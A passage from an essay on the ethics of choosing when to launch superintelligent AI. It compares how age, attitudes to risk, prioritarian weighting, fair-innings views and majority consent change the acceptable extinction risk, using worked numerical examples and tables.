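Someone who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths and wants risks to be equal must prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death. They must therefore prefer people to share the same fate. Applied to AI, this reasoning favours a 97% risk of extinction over the certain death of 97% of people.

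The result depends on judging outcomes only by how many people die. Someone might prefer equal risks because unequal ones are unfair to the person who bears the larger risk, but still not want a higher chance that both people die. Keeney's model also counts the last death like any other, so it leaves out the loss of everyone who would have lived later.

A 2017 review by Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. When people compare one large accident with many small ones that kill the same total number, they often don't consider the large one worse, and sometimes prefer it. One reason to prefer a shared fate may be that if a family dies together, nobody is left to grieve.

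Such accidents kill dozens or thousands of people and leave billions alive, so attitudes to them can't settle how people should feel about extinction. Those attitudes do suggest that deaths in an AI catastrophe wouldn't be worse than the same number of separate deaths just because they happen at once. A stronger reason to consider the catastrophe worse is that nobody would be left to continue anything people had started. Separate risks would also let each person accept or refuse their own, which is impossible when a single launch exposes everyone to the same risk.

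## Can one level of risk be right for people who differ so much?

Nobody can opt out of a launch or have one early on their own, so people with very different risk thresholds have to share one decision. Suppose a population consists of a healthy 25-year-old, a 55-year-old and a frail 85-year-old, who would prefer launching now to waiting if the risk of catastrophe were below 1%, 10% and 50% respectively. If the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year, these thresholds correspond to chances of dying this year of about 0.2%, 1.3% and 11%. The middle figure is high for a healthy 55-year-old, but the other two are realistic.

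These three people all want to launch today if the risk is below 1% and to wait if it is above 50%. Between those levels, which include the 10% Hinton endorsed, they disagree about when to launch. If success brings 1,400 years of life, they would all prefer launching today to never launching, unless the risk was above 96%.

### What each rule would choose

The table below shows the highest risk at which each rule would allow a launch, and how long a 20% risk would take to fall to that level.

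| Rule | Launch once the risk is below | Time for a 20% risk to fall that far |
|---|---|---|
| The most cautious person decides | 1% | 28 years |
| The median person decides | 10% | 7 years |
| Largest total of expected years, if success gives everyone 1,400 | 27% | None |
| Largest total, if success gives the 85-year-old only 100 years | 8% | 8 years |

Letting the most cautious person decide protects the 25-year-old but harms the 85-year-old, who would have less than a 5% chance of living another 28 years even if their risk of death never rose. Applied to eight billion people, the rule would also let the person least willing to launch decide for everyone, however unusual their reasons.

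The median rule matches a majority vote. Two of the three people favour a launch at any risk below 10%, and two oppose it at any risk above that. But a vote ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose, so the result would be 10% whether the 85-year-old's threshold were 11% or 90%.

Adding up expected years takes into account how much each person gains or loses. Suppose the risk is 20% today and will be 18% in a year. Waiting the year adds about 27 years to the 25-year-old's life expectancy and 15 to the 55-year-old's, but cuts the 85-year-old's by 87. Launching today therefore gives the group over 45 more expected years than waiting, although two of its three members would vote to wait.

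Now suppose the 85-year-old's body is too damaged for full rejuvenation, and success would give them 100 years instead of 1,400. Their threshold falls only from 50% to 46%, because they still have an 11% chance of dying before a launch next year. But waiting now loses them only about 5 expected years, far less than the other two gain, so the group should wait. The individual thresholds are almost the same as before, but maximizing the group's total expected years now requires a risk below 8% instead of 27%.

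The total therefore depends on how much is at stake for each person, as well as on their threshold. In the timing model, the group's threshold is a weighted average of the individual ones:

p* (group) = Σ wᵢ · p*ᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = Vᵢ · (μᵢ + r)

Here Vᵢ is a person's life expectancy after a success, μᵢ is their mortality hazard and r is the rate of safety progress. The weight wᵢ measures how strongly a change in the risk affects that person's choice between launching and waiting. The formula also assumes that a year of life is equally valuable to everyone, and neither votes nor life tables can confirm that assumption.

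In the real world, the choice of rule makes a large difference if only years of life count. The world's average death rate gives a threshold of about 6%, but the median person, who is a little over 30, has a threshold of about 1%. Deaths are concentrated among a minority of people, whose large losses from delay count towards the total but hardly affect the median. With a 3% discount rate and a doubling in quality of life, the gap is proportionally much smaller, at about 16% against 12%.

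### Who counts as worse off?

Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that they should want an earlier launch than someone who simply adds up benefits. The worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or sick can't wait for a safer launch.

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) defends a version of this view in which a person's weight depends on how they rank from worst off to best off. Among three people, Buchak's example function gives the worst off five times the weight of the best off, and the middle person three times the weight of the best off. The next table applies these weights to the case where success gives everyone 1,400 years. Its last row instead leaves out anyone who has already reached 70.

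| Who gets priority | Weights at 25, 55 and 85 | Group's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1, 1, 1 | 27% |
| People with the fewest years left | 1, 3, 5 | 37% |
| People who have lived the fewest years | 5, 3, 1 | 13% |
| Only people who have not reached 70 | 1, 1, 0 | 6% |

Giving priority to the worse off can therefore support either speed or caution, though its effect is probably smaller in the real population. If people over 70 make up 6% of humanity and account for half of all deaths, doubling their weight raises the threshold from 6% to about 9%, and halving it lowers the threshold to about 5%.

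Bostrom thinks it is a misfortune to have few years left, and rejects the idea that people are better off for having already lived a long time. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let whoever takes it live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived fewer years.

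That seems right, but both patients in this example would die at the same age without the drug and at the same age with it. Suppose instead that a 25-year-old and an 85-year-old each have one year left, and the dose would give either of them 20 more. Most people would probably give it to the 25-year-old, who would otherwise live only to 26. An AI catastrophe would also kill some people at 25 and others at 85.

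The "fair innings" view, which Bostrom associates with John Harris's 1985 book *The Value of Life* and a 1997 paper by Alan Williams, explains this judgement. It holds that people who die before the normal age have been cheated of their share of life. Since the 85-year-old has had a fair innings and the 25-year-old has not, there is a serious reason against risking the younger person's life to save the older person's.

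But the same view can favor launching AI over never launching it. If a 25-year-old has an 80% chance of reaching 70 without AI, and a 97% chance after a successful launch, launching improves their chance of a fair innings as long as the risk is below about 17%. The view mainly supports waiting while AI gets safer, since a healthy 25-year-old is unlikely to die in the meantime.

Bostrom prefers to measure total lifespan rather than years already lived. He suggests that in rich countries, people around 80 may have the shortest total lives, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and people much older than 80 have already lived longer than most. This would again support speed. But at today's American death rates, a 20-year-old can expect to live to 78 and an 80-year-old to 89, so medical progress would have to add more than 11 years to the young person's life before the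 80-year-old had the shorter total lifespan. That is possible in the longest-lived countries if lifespans keep rising, but it is too uncertain to decide whose interests should count for more.

A breakthrough without superintelligence would strengthen his case. If ordinary research were going to make 200-year lifespans possible in 30 years, the 25-year-old would probably benefit and the 85-year-old almost certainly would not. The 85-year-old would then be worse off in both years left and total lifespan. Young people who are terminally ill are already worse off by both measures, so the prioritarian case for speed is stronger for them than for the old.

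### Short prospects or short lives?

These weights depend on what people can expect if nobody launches, but a prioritarian might instead give priority to people whose lives turn out to be short. *Assessing risky social situations* describes a problem for views that consider only people's prospects. On such a view, climate change can count as harmless if each person might gain or lose from it, even though the eventual result is certain to count as catastrophic on the same view.

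Suppose the three people would live to 78, 82 and 90 without a launch, while a catastrophe would kill them at 25, 55 and 85. To give priority to short lives, suppose also that the value of a life to the group rises with the logarithm of its total length, so extending a life from 25 years to 50 counts as much as extending one from 50 to 100.

| What success offers | Breakeven risk, all years equal | With priority for short lives |
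|---|---|---|
| 20 extra years | 41% | 29% |
| 1,400 more years | 98% | 84% |

Priority now favours caution, because the worst result is the death of the 25-year-old. But the same method can override what everyone wants. If success brings 1,400 years, all three people, including the 25-year-old, would accept a risk of up to 96% rather than never launch, but the method rejects any risk above 84% to protect the 25-year-old.

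### Choosing for people whose attitude to risk is unknown

People of the same age and health may still disagree about how much risk is reasonable. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) considers whether someone choosing for others may use any rational attitude to risk, must use a particular one, or must defer to the attitudes of the people affected. Buchak argues that we should defer to a person's attitude to risk when we know it and be cautious when we don't.

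Buchak gives the example of an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle extremely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. A person might reasonably choose heat for their own shoulder, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for somebody else. She concludes that we should assume others have the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable, unless we know otherwise.

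On her view, we shouldn't impose a risk on someone just because most people would take it. If most people like chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy chocolate for someone whose taste is unknown. But we shouldn't choose heat for a stranger if a sizeable minority would refuse it, even if most people would accept it. Applied to AI, her view would be an objection to letting the median person decide.

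But unlike ice, which is fairly safe, waiting for AI to improve is not safe for an 85-year-old. Caution also doesn't make the same level of risk acceptable for everyone. The table below compares ordinary expected years with a cautious calculation that squares the probability of success.

| Age | Success adds 20 years | With caution | Success gives 1,400 years | With caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
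| 25 | 27% | 15% | 96% | 81% |
| 55 | 43% | 24% | 98% | 86% |
| 85 | 80% | 55% | 99.6% | 94% |

If success brings 1,400 years of life, only extreme caution would make the breakeven risk low. Someone with 40 years left would refuse any risk above 10% only if they raised the probability of success to about the 34th power. They would then treat a 99% chance of a cure as if it were 71%. Buchak calls it unreasonable to stay at home forever for fear of a car accident, and this much caution seems similar. Her argument therefore supports a low limit only if success offers modest benefits or people can wait. She admits that nobody can draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable caution.

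She also uses the argument to defend giving priority to the worse off. She argues that people choosing rules for society without knowing who they will be should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose cautiously, so they would give extra weight to the worst positions. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, calls the equal-chance assumption untenable. Buchak (2026) still argues that taking risks for others is closely connected to distributing benefits among them.

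Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, starts with two natural requirements: society should become more cautious if its members do, and it should prefer one gamble to another if everybody does. He proves that, as long as people's rankings of risk-free outcomes stay the same, society must then always copy one individual's attitude to risk. This rules out averaging everyone's attitudes as a compromise, so anyone who accepts both requirements still has to decide whose attitude society should copy.

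### When everyone prefers the option that turns out worse

Simon Blessenohl raised a further problem in 2020. According to *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), he argued that respecting different attitudes to risk can force a choice between an option that everyone likes less and one that is sure to turn out worse. Suppose Ann is cautious, Bob enjoys risk, and a coin flip decides how many extra years of life each gets.

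| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 9, Bob 19 | Ann 9, Bob 0 |
| Option B | Ann 20, Bob 10 | Ann 0, Bob 10 |

Ann prefers option A because it guarantees her 9 years, and Bob prefers it because it gives him a chance of 19. But if it doesn't matter which of them gets which lifespan, option B turns out better however the coin lands. If it lands heads, the lifespans are 20 and 10 years instead of 19 and 9, and if it lands tails, they are 10 and 0 instead of 9 and 0.

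In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel argues that Buchak's approach can recommend options that everyone affected rationally rejects, and options that guarantee a worse distribution. He thinks this undermines her argument for giving priority to the worse off.

One reply is to override Ann and Bob's preferences and choose option B. This gives them more years in total, but it ignores what two rational and well-informed people want for themselves. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* instead proposes judging a choice by the complaints each person could make about it. If Bob gets the gamble he wanted and ends up with nothing, his complaint is presumably weaker than if somebody had forced the gamble on him.

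In *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, Cibinel (2024) argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk requires us to care about more than how well off they end up. Suppose one medicine will completely cure one of two patients, chosen by chance, and leave the other ill, while a second medicine will partly cure both. If both patients are bold, we should use the first medicine, and if both are cautious, we should use the second. Each medicine has the same possible effects on their health in both cases, so we can't tell from health alone which result is better.

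One problem with this reply is that, as Cibinel proves, any theory of this kind either neglects people's welfare in an important way or gives some people's welfare more weight because of their attitude to risk, even when no risk is involved. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021) finds a similar conflict between rationality, respect for preferences, and the requirement to ignore attitudes to risk when nothing is uncertain.

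This conflict doesn't arise in the choice between launching AI and never launching it. A launch turns out better if it succeeds and worse if it fails, so neither option is sure to be worse. Blessenohl's problem is more relevant when people can take separate risks, for example by volunteering for experimental treatments designed by AI. In that case, it seems best to let Bob gamble and Ann refuse. A launch is a harder case because Bob can't take the risk without imposing it on Ann.

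### Asking for consent

Haggstrom thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He doesn't require everyone to agree, because that would amount to a complete ban, which even he thinks might go too far. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent and considers the omission elitist.

A majority requirement would block some launches that benefit people in total. In the group of three, it would block a launch at a 20% risk, even though launching would give them more expected years in total than waiting a year. It would also allow some launches over a minority's objections. At a 5% risk, the 55-year-old and the 85-year-old could outvote the 25-year-old. This is a weaker standard than surgery requires, since a surgeon can't operate on a patient just because most other patients agree.

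The size of the majority matters too. Haggstrom gives no figure, but suppose he means two-thirds. About a third of the world's people are under 20, so if everyone voted according to the timing model, a launch would need the support of people aged about 20. They would accept a risk of up to 0.3% if only years count, or 11% with a 3% discount rate and a doubling in quality of life. But children can't give informed consent, and if only adults voted, the deciding voters would be in their early thirties. They would accept up to about 1% if only years count.

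Real voters would also consider their children, their religion and how much they trust AI companies, so the model can't predict the result. One reason to ask for their consent is that they could refuse for reasons that life expectancy leaves out, and no government or company would have to decide which of their reasons deserved weight.

Delay may also need consent, since people who die while waiting never agreed to wait, but launching arguably needs stronger consent because it imposes a new danger and waiting doesn't. Similarly, a patient who needs a transplant can't demand that healthy strangers accept a 5% risk of death to provide one, however much the patient would gain. The deaths during a delay still matter, and a majority that votes to wait should take them into account.

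Bostrom said in the forum discussion that the outcome would probably depend on processes that were neither morally ideal nor as legitimate as possible, so the main question was how people might influence them. He is probably right that nobody will hold a world referendum. But consent could still influence smaller decisions, such as whether a parliament allows a company to train its next system. Developers aren't entitled to ignore the public just because there is no perfect procedure.

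### Would the launch ever come?

If people can vote again every year, each new group of decision-makers might postpone the launch again. In the timing model, a steadily falling risk prevents endless delay because the best delay shrinks with the risk. Once a 50% risk has fallen to 45% after a year, Bostrom's average person should wait another 8.4 years instead of 9.4, so a new group of average people would choose the same launch date as the last.

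The delay can still be very long. If the people deciding were always 20 years old, they would wait about 50 years for a 50% risk to fall to 0.3%. If they were always 40, the risk started at 20%, and safety improved by only 2% a year, they would wait about 61 years. By the end of either delay, most of the people who were adults at the start would be dead.

Falling risk isn't enough to justify a launch for people whose death rate is already as low as a launch could make it, which is true of some healthy 20-year-olds on Bostrom's assumptions. If only years of life counted, they would have no reason to prefer a launch this year to one next year, even if AI were perfectly safe. They would have a reason if a launch also improved their lives. With a 3% discount rate and a doubling in quality of life, their threshold is about 11%, and a 50% risk would fall to that level in 14 years. Bostrom also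 finds that launching after a moderate wait could be best even if people stopped dying altogether, as long as the launch improved their lives, they were impatient, and AI kept getting safer.

Endless delay is a greater danger if the risk stops falling. Suppose it stays at 80% forever. A launch then gives a person of any age 280 expected years of life, so waiting another year is worthwhile as long as their chance of dying that year is below 1 in 280. A 40-year-old has a chance of about 1 in 500 and should wait until about 47. But if 40-year-olds are always in charge, each new group will plan to launch in seven years and nobody ever will, even though every group would have preferred launching when its members turned 47 to never launching.

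At a constant 50% risk, people should wait only until about age 30, so the 40-year-olds would launch immediately. Whether a launch ever happens then depends on who is in charge. Counting everyone's interests equally largely solves this problem, because the population always includes many old people. With the world's average death rate, launching immediately gives the highest total of expected years of life at any constant risk below about 91%.

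Bostrom also describes a psychological cause of endless delay. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may keep putting it off for another minute, because people often give far more weight to an unpleasant experience now than to the same experience later. Decision-makers might likewise postpone the launch when its date arrives, and do so again the next day.

Falling risk helps less with this problem, because one more day of delay seems to do so little harm. The average person's chance of dying on a given day is about 1 in 48,000. Someone who ignored overnight safety progress and gave today's danger only 2% more weight than tomorrow's would keep postponing until the risk of catastrophe fell to about 0.1%. Decision-makers could avoid this by agreeing in advance to launch once the risk fell below a certain level, such as 6%. They would need a reliable way to measure the risk, and their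 successors would have to keep the agreement.
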